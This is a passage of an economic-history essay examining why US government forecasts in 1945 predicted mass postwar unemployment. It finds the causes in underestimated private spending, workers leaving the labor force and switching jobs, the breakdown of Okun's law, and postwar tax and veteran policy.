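The remaining error, 4.8 million, is in the number of jobs. It could have come from the output forecast or from the assumptions about hours and output per hour. Sapir found that output per hour had fallen by about 6 percent by the second quarter of 1946, which is what Hagen had assumed for the following quarter. Other estimates put the fall nearer 10 percent, and using that figure would have added more than 2 million jobs to the forecast for that spring. But Sapir concluded that the main mistake was in the output forecast. The similar size of the errors in output and employment supports this. For the first quarter of 1946, the forecast was about 8 percent too low for GNP, in early-1945 prices, and about 9 percent too low for civilian employment.

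On April 3, 1946, President Truman put unemployment at around three million, "lower than any of us thought possible six months ago" (Truman Library, 1946), though Woytinsky had thought such a low figure possible.

### Why small errors became a huge one

Unemployment in these forecasts was a residual, calculated by subtracting one large estimate from another, so it contained the errors of both. If the labor force is 60 million and unemployment is 2 million, a 1 percent error in the labor force is 600,000 people, or 30 percent of the unemployed. Over fiscal 1946, which ran from July 1945 to June 1946, the forecasters overestimated the labor force by 4 percent and underestimated civilian employment by 6 percent. Those errors weren't terrible for a forecast made in the weeks after a world war, but they led to a forecast of 6.0 million for average unemployment, 186 percent above the actual average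 of 2.1 million.

Even an accurate forecast of the labor force wouldn't have been enough to predict unemployment accurately. Rufus Tucker, an economist who commented on Sapir's paper, had published his own projection in January 1945. Averaged over 1945 and 1946 to match the fiscal year, it put the labor force at 60.6 million, which was exactly right. Its figure for civilian employment was 2.3 million too low, an error of less than 5 percent. Yet it implied unemployment of 4.15 million, about twice the actual number.

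Woytinsky thought this problem made the method useless. In comments that he and his colleagues wrote on Hagen's paper, he explained his warning that the forecast could be off by 8 million. A 3 percent error in the labor force would be about 2 million people. He allowed another 3 percent for GNP and at least 3 percent each for output per hour and weekly hours, and rounded these three up to 10 percent of employment, or 6 million jobs. He later told Sapir that the error could be as large as 10 million.

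These are worst cases, since Woytinsky assumed that every error would push unemployment the same way. If the four errors were independent and each was about 3 percent, they would partly offset each other, and a typical error would be a little under 4 million. Hagen's forecasts were off by 4.4 million in late 1945 and 5.4 million in early 1946, between that figure and Woytinsky's limit. Even an error of a little under 4 million is larger than the number of people who were actually unemployed, so a forecast of this kind could hardly distinguish full employment from a serious recession.

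Hagen accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. In his reply to the comments he called unemployment "a small final residual in a chain of causation", which he thought any forecaster would struggle to predict by any method. The number of jobs depends on output, so a small error in forecasting output will always become a large percentage error in unemployment. This is a good defense against critics who mocked the 186 percent, but a weaker defense of the forecast, because an error of 4.8 million jobs is serious even as a share of total employment, and the forecast was also well off on output, which isn't a residual.

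Hagen also defended the method because it forces a forecaster's estimates to be consistent with one another. For example, a forecaster using it could not predict high consumer spending along with an income too low to pay for it. Clayton Gehman, another economist who commented on Sapir's paper, objected that consistent arithmetic doesn't show that the assumptions are realistic. The forecast for the last quarter of 1945 supports his objection. Its figures for spending, income and output agree to within rounding, but its GNP figure was $20 billion too low.

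Hagen wrote that he knew of no way to forecast unemployment other than to subtract employment from the labor force. Woytinsky had in effect subtracted unemployment from the labor force instead. For 1950, he took a labor force of 60 million, allowed 2.5 million for people between jobs, and got 57.5 million employed. If his labor force estimate was off by a million, his employment figure would be off by less than 2 percent and his unemployment figure wouldn't change. But a forecaster who works this way has to decide at the start whether jobs will be plentiful, which is what the economists disagreed about in 1945.

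## Why did private spending rise when government spending collapsed?

Jobs were plentiful in 1946 because private buyers replaced nearly three-quarters of the spending the government cut. Between the first half of 1945 and the second quarter of 1946, the government reduced its purchases by $61.5 billion a year, while households, firms and foreign customers raised theirs by $45.1 billion. The table gives Sapir's figures for each kind of spending, at annual rates and not adjusted for inflation.

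| $ billion a year | First half 1945 | Last quarter 1945 | First quarter 1946 | Second quarter 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchases | 98.2 | 57.2 | 39.6 | 36.7 |
| Private buildings, equipment and inventories | 6.0 | 12.7 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| Net exports | −0.9 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Consumer durable goods | 7.2 | 9.0 | 11.7 | 13.1 |
| Nondurable goods | 63.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 74.0 |
| Services, including rent | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 35.0 |
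| GNP | 206.6 | 185.2 | 183.7 | 190.2 |

Spending on nondurable goods jumped by $12 billion in the first winter and then leveled off. Spending on buildings, equipment and inventories started much lower and kept climbing. The government's forecasters had underestimated both.

### Correcting the forecast one mistake at a time

To find out which mistake mattered most, Sapir reran the government's forecast, changing only one thing each time. He tried the correct total for autonomous spending, the correct link between GNP and disposable income, and a different equation for consumer spending.

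| GNP, $ billion a year | Last quarter 1945 | First quarter 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 164.6 | 161.8 |
| With autonomous spending corrected | 173 | 167 |
| With the link from GNP to disposable income corrected | 171 | 172 |
| With one equation for all consumer spending | 177 | 170 |
| Actual | 185.2 | 183.7 |

Autonomous spending in late 1945 was $4.9 billion higher than the forecasters had expected. By their multiplier, that would add about $7 billion to GNP, and Sapir put the effect slightly higher. In early 1946 the total was only $2.7 billion above the forecast, because two much larger errors almost canceled. The government bought $9.4 billion less than expected, and investment, including net exports, was $9.8 billion higher. Sapir suspected, though he had no way to measure it, that a dollar of investment did more for jobs than a dollar of government spending, since a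 good deal of the government's money went to soldiers' pay and to interest for banks and rich people, who saved much of it.

The forecasters underestimated investment partly because they expected firms to spend a good part of their budgets on surplus government factories and machines, and buying existing assets adds nothing to GNP. But the government sold its surplus slowly, and firms bought new equipment. Many firms also seem to have raised their investment plans when sales exceeded expectations, in which case investment wasn't really autonomous.

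The forecasters also underestimated how much of GNP would reach households. In late 1945, households had about $7 billion more disposable income than the forecasters' equation predicted from actual GNP. In early 1946 they had $9 or $10 billion more. Most of the difference came from policy. Taxes fell further than the forecasters had assumed, and wages, farm prices and payments to veterans rose more.

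For consumer spending, Sapir replaced the forecasters' separate equations with a single prewar equation for everything consumers buy. For 1945, in billions of dollars, it is:

Spending = 7.3 + 0.806 × disposable income

With the forecasters' own link between disposable income and GNP, this becomes:

Spending = 41.0 + 0.383 × GNP

Adding the $68.3 billion that they expected from government purchases and investment gives GNP = 109.3 + 0.383 × GNP, so GNP is $177 billion. The multiplier rises from 1.42 to 1.62 because households now spend 80.6 cents of each extra dollar of disposable income instead of 62.7.

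No single correction closes the whole gap. The new consumption equation closes 60 percent of it in late 1945 but less than 40 percent in early 1946. In early 1946, correcting disposable income closes the most, a little under half.

The three gains can't be added together either. For late 1945 they total $27 billion, but the whole gap was only $21 billion, partly because some spending is counted twice. Better figures for veterans' clothing count as a gain in autonomous spending, but the single consumption equation already covers those purchases. One event could also cause several errors. The early release of soldiers lowered government purchases by cutting the army's payroll, but it also raised disposable income, because the government paid more per discharged veteran than it had paid per soldier.

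With all three corrections, the equations give about $193 billion for late 1945 and $180 billion for early 1946. The first figure is nearly $8 billion too high and the second nearly $4 billion too low, because households didn't follow the single equation exactly.

### Why households bought so much

The forecasters had a good reason for using separate equations. During the war, households couldn't buy cars or refrigerators, and they saved the money instead of spending it on other things. From 1942 to 1944, total consumer spending was 15 to 17 percent below the level implied by its prewar relation to income, while spending on nondurable goods stayed within 7 percent of the level implied by its own. Cars were still scarce in the summer of 1945, so the forecasters expected households to go on saving what they would normally have spent on them.

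Households did the opposite. The table compares their spending in the first quarter of 1946 with what the prewar equations predict from their actual disposable income.

| First quarter 1946, $ billion a year | Prewar equations | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable goods | 16.6 | 11.7 | −4.9 |
| Rent | 6.9 | 6.1 | −0.8 |
| Other services | 31.6 | 28.1 | −3.5 |
| Nondurable goods | 63.5 | 75.1 | +11.6 |
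| All consumer spending | 118.6 | 121.0 | +2.4 |

In *A Post-Mortem on Transition Predictions of National Product* (1946), Klein blamed the use of separate equations for different kinds of consumer spending. In Sapir's summary, households first decide how much of their income to spend and only then decide what to buy. A family that couldn't get a car bought more clothes and restaurant meals, and total spending went back to its prewar relation to income. Fujita and colleagues instead say that Klein blamed the treatment of investment as autonomous and the lack of time lags in the equations. But in a passage that the economist John Cochrane quotes, Klein called it "immediately obvious" that the forecast had failed on consumer spending.

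The evidence for his view comes mostly from 1946. In the last quarter of 1945, households spent $113.0 billion. From their actual income, the forecasters' equations predict $107.4 billion and the single equation predicts $117.7 billion, so both are off by about $5 billion. In the first quarter of 1946, the forecasters' equations are off by $10.2 billion and the single equation by $2.4 billion. In the second quarter, the single equation is almost exact.

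This could be luck. Sapir had fitted the equation to eight prewar years in which disposable income never exceeded $80 billion, and in early 1946 it was $138 billion. Woytinsky (1947), in *What Was Wrong in Forecasts of Postwar Depression?*, dismissed all equations of this kind. In a passage that Cafe Hayek reprints, he wrote that visitors to national parks can be fitted very closely to car accidents in Australia, and that nobody should extend such a curve beyond its data. He expected Klein to produce a better equation, and thought forecasters would keep its results only if they liked them. Klein had a partial answer, since he had made his forecast in the summer of 1945, before he could know which equation would fit.

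During the second half of 1946, spending on durable goods rose from $13 billion to nearly $17 billion a year. Spending on nondurable goods rose from $74 billion to nearly $82 billion, 17 percent more than its prewar relation to income would have predicted. This suggests that people hadn't been buying food and clothes only because they couldn't get cars, since they didn't cut back once cars returned. Higher prices account for some of the increase. Fujita and colleagues put the rise in prices at 20 percent in the year and a half after the war. Sapir thought Klein had explained a large part of the forecasting error, but that his explanation was too mechanical to account for all of it.

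Sapir put much of the rest down to the national mood. People wanted to enjoy themselves after years of saving and doing without, and it was no longer unpatriotic to spend. Many also ended the war with worn-out clothes and linen, a shortage that wartime spending figures had hidden because people were paying more for shoddier goods. Millions of veterans needed civilian clothes and were setting up homes. The forecasters had allowed $2 billion for all of this. Sapir admitted that he couldn't measure a mood, but noted that sales of jewelry, alcohol and restaurant meals were unusually high for people's incomes.

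Households' disposable income in early 1946 was only 2.5 percent lower than in the first half of 1945. The big change was in saving, which fell from 27 percent of disposable income to 12 percent. Cochrane thinks Klein came close to a better theory, the permanent income theory that Milton Friedman later developed. Under that theory, people base their spending on the income they expect over many years, so they don't cut back much when one year's pay drops. That may well describe a soldier between jobs, but it isn't needed to explain why households as a whole kept spending, because their income fell so little.

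### Did people spend their wartime savings?

The usual explanation for the boom is that people spent the money they had saved during the war. Sapir reports that households had at times saved as much as 30 percent of their disposable income, against a normal 10 to 15 percent. By 1945 they had built up huge holdings of cash, bank deposits and government savings bonds, which they could spend quickly. Woytinsky had expected them to spend these savings because he thought people in wartime save "mainly for a bright day".

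Few people said they planned to spend their savings. Early in 1946 the Bureau of Agricultural Economics interviewed about 3,000 households for the Federal Reserve, which published the results in *A national survey of liquid assets* (1946). Most preferred to pay for cars and appliances out of their income, or perhaps to borrow. According to Time's *How Much Prosperity*, more than half of those with bank deposits had decided to leave them alone that year except in an emergency. The savings were also concentrated in a small group. The tenth of households with the most liquid assets held 60 percent of the total, with at least $3,400 each, while the poorest fifth by income held 7 percent.

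Sapir didn't think this settled the matter. The survey left out cash, and its answers, scaled up to the whole country, missed large amounts of known bank deposits. Even so, people's stated plans implied that they might put perhaps $10 billion of savings into durable goods in 1946. His main objection was that the interviewers asked whether people planned to draw on their savings, when someone with money in the bank may instead feel free to save less out of each paycheck.

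The national totals are also evidence against the idea that people drew down their savings. Fujita and colleagues cite Higgs's finding that households as a whole didn't reduce their financial assets after the war. Bank deposits are a poor test, because when one person spends a deposit, the money moves to someone else's account. Government bonds are a better test, because households could cash them in. By Higgs's figures, individuals held $64.0 billion of federal debt at the end of 1945 and $64.1 billion a year later.

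The saving rate did fall, from 25.5 percent in 1944 to 9.5 percent in 1946 and 4.3 percent in 1947, according to the later data that Higgs uses, which give lower rates than Sapir's. But households were still saving, and the 1947 rate was only slightly below the roughly 5 percent of the better prewar years.

Households can spend much more by saving less, without cashing in any bonds. For example, a family with $3,000 a year after tax that saves a quarter of it spends $2,250. If it goes back to saving a tenth, it spends $2,700, which is 20 percent more, and its savings still grow. Higgs argues that the consumer boom came from such a fall in the saving rate and from rising money incomes.

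I would put it this way: the figures rule out the simplest savings story, in which people cashed in their bonds to buy cars.

They don't rule out Sapir's version, in which a family stopped saving a quarter of its pay because it already had bonds. There are two reasons to doubt that this effect was large. Fujita and colleagues find that households went back to spending about the same share of their income as before the war. The 20 percent rise in prices also cut what wartime savings could buy by a sixth. But factories still couldn't make enough cars in 1946, and people might have spent a larger share of their income if more cars had been available.

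### A shortage of houses, cars and machines

A later Cafe Hayek post about Klein points out that a correct forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster's reasoning was right, because other explanations can predict the same boom. Fujita and colleagues offer one that doesn't depend on wartime savings or a multiplier. They argue that the war had left the country short of capital, in which they include houses, cars and appliances as well as factories and machines. People started replacing it as soon as the government stopped taking so much of the country's output.

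A shortage of durable goods can cause a large burst of buying. Suppose a country has 30 million cars, a tenth of them wear out each year, and people buy 3 million a year to keep the number steady. If factories make no cars for three years, about 22 million remain. To get back to 30 million within two years, people have to buy about 6.5 million a year, more than twice the usual number. Samuelson was right that people don't later buy every car they would have bought during the shortage, but sales can still double if everyone who is overdue for a car buys one at about the same time.

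Fujita and colleagues put this idea into a mathematical model with one representative household, which chooses how much to work, consume and invest. In every quarter, the economy's output has to cover all three uses:

Consumption + investment + government purchases ≤ output

Consumption here means nondurable goods and services, while investment includes houses and consumer durables. Output depends on hours worked, technology and the capital stock, including the plants that the government built and private firms ran. The researchers used historical data through 1947 for government spending, the armed forces and government-built plants, and estimated technology from output per hour. They then calculated what the household would choose.

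In wartime, the government takes a large share of output. This makes the household poorer, so it works more. It also cuts investment much more than consumption, since putting off a new car for a year hurts less than going without meals. From early 1942, private capital wears out slightly faster than the household replaces it. By 1945 the stock is far below its normal peacetime level, which makes an extra house or machine unusually valuable. When government purchases fall, the household uses the freed output to build more houses and machines.

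Wartime savings play no part in the model's explanation of the rise in private spending, because the government pays for the war with a tax that doesn't depend on what people earn, and it makes no difference whether it collects the tax at once or borrows and collects it later. A war bond adds nothing to the household's wealth, because the household will also pay the taxes that redeem it. There is no Keynesian multiplier either, since government purchases use up output without giving the household a reason to spend more. Even so, the model tracks actual GDP and hours worked well during the war, and it reproduces the collapse and recovery of investment. It predicts a bigger postwar jump in consumption than actually occurred.

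The model's good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fujita and colleagues adjusted some of its settings to match the 1940s. Economists often assume that investment rises by 1 percent when the value of capital rises by 1 percent relative to its cost. Fujita and colleagues assumed that it rises by 20 percent, to capture how quickly investment recovered. They also assumed that from the spring of 1940 the household foresaw the whole course of the war, which they admit is far too much foresight. The bigger limitation for the question of jobs is that the household can always work as many hours as it wants, so the model has no unemployment and can't test Samuelson's fear that rising unemployment would scare buyers off.

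Some evidence helps separate the capital shortage explanation from the savings explanation. People can spend savings on anything, whereas a shortage of capital should mainly raise spending on things that last. Private spending rose $45.1 billion up to the second quarter of 1946. Buildings, equipment, inventories and consumer durables made up $23.9 billion of the rise, and nondurable goods and services made up $12.9 billion. The other $8.3 billion was net exports, which had more to do with shortages abroad. The steady holdings of government bonds also fit the capital shortage better. But the jump in spending on food and clothing in the first winter fits the savings explanation at least as well, and it fits Klein's explanation too. A better test would compare families with similar incomes and equally old cars but different amounts of savings, to see which spent more of their pay.

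Cheap credit may also have contributed to the investment boom. From the end of the war through 1948, the government paid between 0.38 and 1.14 percent on its short-term debt, while prices rose by an average of 8.5 percent a year. Anyone who could borrow at a low rate to buy a house or a machine would have gained as prices went up. Fujita and colleagues think cheap credit could have been a significant stimulus, but they left it out of their model and haven't estimated how much of the boom it explains.

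## Why did so few of the released workers become unemployed?

Strong private spending kept employers hiring, but it can't fully explain why so few released workers were unemployed in the first winter of peace, because fewer civilians had jobs that winter than before V-J Day. The table uses figures from Hagen and Kirkpatrick, which differ slightly from Sapir's for early 1946.

| Millions of people | First half 1945 | First quarter 1946 | Second quarter 1946 |
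|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | 12.2 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Civilian employment | 51.6 | 51.2 | 52.9 |
| Unemployment | 0.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Labor force | 64.6 | 58.9 | 58.8 |

By early 1946 the armed forces had shrunk by 7.2 million people and civilian employment by 0.4 million, yet unemployment had risen by only 1.9 million. The other 5.7 million had left the labor force. They weren't all veterans, since many veterans took jobs that other people had left. That spring, civilian employment grew by 1.7 million, which matched the number of people still leaving the armed forces.

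### Veterans who rested or studied

In January 1946 only 75 percent of veterans were working or looking for work. Almost 20 percent said they were taking a vacation first, according to government surveys that Fujita and colleagues collected. The military had hurried to get men home around Christmas, which probably made a break more tempting. A fifth of the 8.6 million veterans is about 1.7 million, in the middle of the range Hagen and Kirkpatrick gave for veterans who rested. They admitted that their forecast had overlooked the possibility that veterans would take time off.

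College and other schooling kept younger men out of the labor force for longer. The share of men aged 20 to 24 who were in school rose from 8 percent in April 1940 to 22 percent in October 1946. Veterans made up 91 percent of the 1946 students, and many had help from the GI Bill, the 1944 law on veterans' benefits. Some students also worked, but the share of men this age who were in school and outside the labor force rose from 7 to 18 percent. That 11-point rise is more than enough to explain why the share of them in the labor force was still nine points below its 1940 level in March 1947. By then, almost all men aged 25 to 44 had returned to the labor force.

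A labor force can also shrink without more people than usual leaving it. Woytinsky pointed out that several million people start or resume work in an ordinary year. If a million fewer do so while the usual number retire or leave, the labor force falls by a million with little hardship.

### Did women leave, or did employers push them out?

Between March 1945 and March 1946 the participation rate fell from 55 to 47 percent for women aged 20 to 24 and from 40 to 34 percent for women aged 25 to 44, which returned both rates to about their 1940 levels. Teenage girls and women over 45 gave up only about half of their wartime gains. Fujita and colleagues conclude that most of the women left the labor force for home life, because the two groups whose rates returned to about their 1940 levels were at the usual ages for having children. More of these women were also marrying, and the married share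 of those aged 20 to 24 rose from 51 percent in 1940 to 58 percent in June 1946.

Direct evidence comes from a Census Bureau survey from March 1951. About 20 million women had worked at some point during the war, and 4.2 million of them held no job after it. Half of these gave family responsibilities as their reason for leaving. Another 18 percent said their family didn't want them to work, and only 4 percent said they had lost their job or couldn't find suitable work. Women had also been leaving before the veterans came back. By March 1944, 2.2 million of the women who were in the labor force at the time of Pearl Harbor had left it, nearly all to keep house.

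The 1951 answers deserve some caution. A woman who lost her job at an aircraft plant, looked for work for two months and then had a baby could truthfully give family as the reason five years later. A woman whose family didn't want her to work may not have made a free choice.

Records from the time make employers look worse. Rose (2018), in *The Rise and Fall of Female Labor Force Participation*, used reports from the U.S. Employment Service, the government's network of job offices. Women's share of the jobs it filled fell from 37.7 percent in mid-1944 to 28.4 percent at the end of 1945, just as veterans with priority for many jobs began to apply. In October 1945 women made up between 60 and 77 percent of the people claiming unemployment benefits in Atlanta, Trenton and Columbus, although they had been about 35 percent of the civilian labor force. At least 60 percent of the openings in those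 cities' job offices were for men only. The jobs open to women paid about half what the claimants had earned before.

Fujita and colleagues reply that a worker who quit to leave the labor force couldn't claim benefits. A woman who planned to stop working when the war ended therefore had a reason to wait to be laid off, while one who wanted to keep working had a reason to look for a new job early. That could inflate the number of women claiming benefits. Rose found that between 38 and 50 percent of female claimants in the three cities gave "housewife" as their usual occupation, which is consistent with this, though the rules required claimants to be looking for work.

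The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveyed workers in the spring of 1945 and again the following winter, and the results bear on both views. A Cato Institute essay reports that 25 percent of the women in war industries planned in the spring to stop working when the war ended, close to the 29 percent who had left the labor force by winter. But Fujita and colleagues, who appear to be using the same survey, report that only 34 percent of the women from aircraft, ordnance and shipbuilding plants still had jobs that winter, against 74 percent of the men. If 34 percent had jobs and 29 percent had left the labor force, the remaining 37 percent were presumably looking for work.

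Those women did lose their jobs against their will, but the official unemployment rate counted them unless they gave up looking for work. The economics writer Frances Coppola thinks millions of women gave up, and the Cato essay tries to refute this. It estimates from the surveys that just under 2 million women planned to leave the labor force after the war. Nonfarm employment of women fell by 2.2 million between August 1945 and February 1946, and about half a million of those women were unemployed in February. So at most about 1.7 million had left the labor force, fewer than had planned to, and the fall in employment can be fully explained without discouraged workers.

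This evidence is less conclusive than it looks. The fall in employment is a net figure, so girls who left school and took a first job would offset some of the women who left work. Some women may also have planned to stop working because they expected employers to turn them away. Some women were probably discouraged from looking for work, though nobody has a good count of them. Even if Coppola is right that counting them would double unemployment, 5.4 million people would have been unemployed in early 1946, still 2.7 million fewer than Hagen projected.

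### Straight from one job to the next

Monthly totals don't show whether a man who left a shipyard in September was selling shoes in October. To find out, Fujita and colleagues used work histories from a 1951 survey. Gladys Palmer of the University of Pennsylvania had organized it with the Census Bureau in Philadelphia, New Haven, Chicago, St. Paul, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Interviewers asked 13,555 people about every job and every spell without one since at least 1940, and recorded the months, the employer and the reason for leaving.

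The economic historian Claudia Goldin rediscovered some of the original records decades later, and Fujita and colleagues found the month-by-month histories on the backs of the cards. The histories cover 7,207 people, almost all of them in Los Angeles, New Haven and Philadelphia, apart from a group of women in Chicago.

People in the sample were describing events up to 11 years old. They may remember the end of a world war better than most periods, but they probably forgot short jobs and short gaps between jobs. Palmer took histories only from people who were at least 25 and had worked for a month or more in 1950. That leaves out women who worked in a war plant and then stayed home, and anyone who lost a war job and never worked again. Unemployment in the sample is lower than in the official figures, although it rises and falls at similar times.

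The table shows what people did next when a job ended.

| Percent of people whose job ended | Went straight to a new employer | Looked for work | Left the labor force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit, 1945–46 | 71.9 | 5.1 | 23.0 |
| Laid off, 1945–46 | 70.7 | 13.1 | 16.2 |
| Discharged from the military, 1945–46 | 63.5 | 9.1 | 27.5 |
| Laid off, 1947–48 | 70.7 | 17.6 | 11.7 |

Seven in ten laid-off workers went straight to another employer. The share was the same in 1947 and 1948, when no war was ending, so 1945 was unusual because the share held up while layoffs soared. Among those who didn't find a job at once, more left the labor force than looked for work in 1945 and 1946, but two years later more looked for work. Those who did look for work at the end of the war didn't take noticeably longer to find it than people in other years of the 1940s.

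Seventy percent is probably too high for war workers in general. Someone who spent three weeks between jobs could easily have forgotten it by 1951. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also found that a quarter of the men from aircraft, ordnance and shipbuilding plants had no job in the winter of 1945–46.

Most released workers who found new jobs also changed industry. Fujita and colleagues followed 290 workers who lost their jobs around the end of the war. The share making durable goods, which included ships, aircraft and weapons, fell from 64 percent a year before the layoff to 24 percent a year after it. Over the same period, the share in shops and wholesale trade rose from 7 to 25 percent, and the share making nondurable goods from 7 to 22 percent. Eighty-six percent had a job a year after the layoff, and about 80 percent of those worked in a different industry. The categories are narrow enough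 that moving from an aircraft plant to a car plant counts as changing industry, but the move out of durable goods was still large.

Factories also needed little time to switch over. In a 1947 study that Fujita and colleagues cite, Joseph Hubbard found that about half of the industries that had to convert expected to reach a break-even rate of production in less than a month. Some companies kept their workers while they retooled. Hagen and Kirkpatrick thought this was partly because of a wartime tax on excess profits. Until the end of 1945, an extra dollar of wages cost a company in the top bracket only 14.5 cents after tax. They believed they had underestimated employment in late 1945 by nearly a million because companies kept these workers.

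### Who moved down

The histories don't record pay, so Fujita and colleagues gave each occupation a score equal to its median income in the 1950 census. Among 1,344 veterans, the average score passed its pre-service level within eight months of discharge, even though most of the men had changed employers. It kept rising, but much of the later rise was the ordinary career progress of young men, since it largely disappears for those over 30.

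Civilians who lost war jobs did worse. Fujita and colleagues compared 306 people whose employers laid them off between January and August 1945 with 3,907 who kept working throughout. The laid-off group's average score dropped sharply, partly because a person without a job scores zero. It then recovered slowly, but did not get back above its starting level in the four years the researchers followed them. Studies of more recent layoffs have found larger and longer-lasting losses.

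Fujita and colleagues think the war had given these workers unusually good jobs, and that they then returned to their normal level. Their scores had been climbing in the months before the layoffs, while in later studies displaced workers' earnings usually slip before they lose their jobs. Even among workers who kept their jobs throughout, scores jumped in early 1945 and fell back after the war.

Earnings tell a similar story, but with bigger losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compared weekly pay with what workers had earned in 1941.

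| Weekly pay, percent above 1941 | Spring 1945 | Winter 1945–46 |
|---|---|---|
| Men in war industries | 80 | 25 |
| Women in war industries | 148 | 59 |
| Men in other manufacturing | 36 | 26 |
| Women in other manufacturing | 70 | 58 |

By winter the war workers had lost all their advantage over other workers of the same sex. That supports the idea of a temporary boost, but it also means the men's average weekly pay had fallen by about 31 percent within a year, and the women's by about 36 percent. Part of the drop came from lost overtime, which an occupation score can't measure.

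### Why falling output cost so few jobs

These moves into lower-paid work meant that the country needed more workers to produce a given amount. Woytinsky used wages as a rough guide to what an hour of work produced. A steelworker who moved to a textile mill would lose about 40 percent of his hourly pay, and a factory worker who moved to construction or a shop would lose 15 percent. He assumed that 30 percent of workers would change jobs and each would then produce 30 percent less per hour. That alone would lower output per hour across the economy by 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). The actual fall was about 6 percent on Sapir's figures.

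Average weekly hours also fell, from 47 in the first seven months of 1945 to 44 in 1946. If output per hour falls by 6 percent as well, each worker produces 12 percent less a week (0.94 × 44/47 = 0.88). An employer who needed 100 people for a job in early 1945 would then need about 114.

Okun's law implied a 12-point rise in unemployment, but the actual rise was three points. The law predicts unemployment from output alone, which works because hours, output per hour and participation usually move with output in a regular way. *Okun's Law and Productivity Fluctuations in the US and EU* (Gordon 2021) gives Arthur Okun's original split from the 1960s. When output falls 1 percent below its trend, about a third of the fall shows up as fewer people in the labor force having jobs, a third as lower output per hour, a sixth as shorter hours and a sixth as lower participation. On that version, output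 must fall 3 percent to raise unemployment by a point, compared with 2 percent in the modern rule.

The relation behind the law is true by definition:

Output = population × participation rate × share of the labor force with a job × hours per worker × output per hour

Output can therefore fall a long way with little unemployment if the other terms fall enough. In 1945–46 the labor force shrank by about 10 percent, hours fell by 6 percent, output per hour fell by 6 percent, and the share of the labor force with a job fell from 99 to about 96 percent. Multiplying the fractions that remained (0.90 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.97) gives 0.77, a fall of 23 percent, close to the 24 percent that Fujita and colleagues measure. The match is partly luck, because the figures come from different sources and cover slightly different months, but it shows that little of the fall had to come from unemployment.

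Fujita and colleagues make the comparison more formally. For each period, they estimate how much output growth changed when the unemployment rate rose by one percentage point, and how much each of the other terms contributed to that change.

| Change in output growth when unemployment rises one point, in percentage points | 1941–49 | 1950–2019 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people in the labor force with jobs | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
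| Participation | −1.25 | −0.27 | −0.98 |
| Hours per worker | −1.25 | −0.42 | −0.83 |
| Output per hour | −0.77 | +0.10 | −0.87 |
| Population and measurement error | 0.00 | −0.33 | +0.34 |
| Total | −4.27 | −1.93 | −2.34 |

Participation accounts for about 42 percent of the difference, output per hour for 37 percent and hours for 35 percent. They add up to more than 100 percent because the last item is negative. People leaving the labor force was the largest single reason Okun's law broke down, but it explains less than half of the difference. In September 2026 Ramey presented a newer version of the study, in which Fujita and colleagues use a new method to divide up the difference and name the same three causes.

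The estimates cover most of the 1940s, including the years when the war was pulling people into work, so they don't measure the 1946 gap directly. They also leave part of it unexplained. Dividing a 24 percent fall in output by 4.27 gives a rise in unemployment of 5.6 points, almost twice the actual rise. Some of the remainder may come from the output figures, since overpriced weapons would exaggerate the fall in both output and output per hour. But applying the modern rule to the current official series, in which real GDP fell 11.6 percent from 1945 to 1946, still gives a rise of about six points.

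## How much did government policy, and the warnings themselves, change the outcome?

The federal government helped to keep people in work in 1946 by cutting taxes and paying veterans generously, but it cut its spending by far more than it gave back. The tax cut was worth about $5.6 billion for 1946, while the annual rate of government purchases fell by $61.5 billion between the first half of 1945 and the spring of 1946. Economists still disagree about whether the support or the spending cuts mattered more. They also disagree about whether the forecasters deserve some credit, since a warning can prompt people to prevent what it predicts.

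### The tax cuts

The Revenue Act of 1945 cut taxes from January 1, 1946. The Senate Finance Committee wrote in *The Revenue Bill of 1945* (1945), the report on its version of the act, that it wanted to encourage businesses to expand and give consumers more to spend. Nearly half of the $5.6 billion in cuts went to individuals. The lowest rate fell from 23 to 19 percent, and about 12 million of the 48 million taxpayers would no longer owe income tax. A married man with two children and a taxable income of $1,900 had owed $42 and would now owe nothing.

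Most of the rest came from repealing the excess-profits tax, which took 95 percent of any profit above the level the law treated as normal. The government had promised to refund a tenth of this tax after the war. In July 1945 Congress let companies take the refund at once, as the Senate Finance Committee's *Tax Adjustment Bill of 1945* (1945) had recommended. That left a rate of 85.5 percent (0.95 × 0.90).

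Wages reduce a company's taxable profit, so a company paying this rate saved 85.5 cents in tax on each extra dollar of wages, and that dollar cost it only 14.5 cents. After the repeal the top corporate rate was 38 percent, so the same dollar cost 62 cents. A company that expected the repeal had good reason to keep its workers through December 1945 and have them clear out the plant and install new machines. Sapir thought this was one reason employment held up so well in converting industries, which were still producing little.

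The same rule encouraged companies to delay sales, because profits earned in January would escape the tax. *Memorandum on the Tax Bill* (1945), sent to Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson that October and now in the papers of Federal Reserve chairman Marriner Eccles, lists this incentive among the harmful effects of the expected repeal. It also estimates that companies would receive more than $4 billion in refunds and related benefits in the coming year. Some of this came from a rule that in effect insured companies against a bad first year of peace, by letting those with poor profits in 1946 reclaim excess-profits tax they had paid in 1944 or 1945.

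### Payments to veterans

Discharged soldiers received mustering-out pay, a lump sum for leaving the service, and could claim benefits under the GI Bill of 1944. Together these came to more per man than military pay. Congress made the benefits more generous than the forecasters had assumed, and the extra payments to veterans more than made up for the unemployment benefits that civilians turned out not to need.

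Under the GI Bill, the government paid for veterans' schooling and gave unemployed veterans $20 a week for up to 52 weeks. Higgs reports that it was supporting about 800,000 veterans as students in September 1946. If all of them had been unemployed instead, he calculates, the unemployment rate would have been 1.4 percentage points higher. That is an upper limit, since many would have found jobs. The count also comes from half a year after unemployment peaked, so it is weak evidence about the first winter after the war.

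The allowance, by contrast, probably raised measured unemployment, as Higgs argues, because it paid veterans to keep looking for work. By his figures, about 900,000 veterans were unemployed in August 1946, or 44 percent of all the unemployed. (He gives the year as 1945, but too few people were unemployed then for the numbers to fit.) If all of them had drawn $20 a week for a year, the cost would have been about $940 million, or half a percent of GNP.

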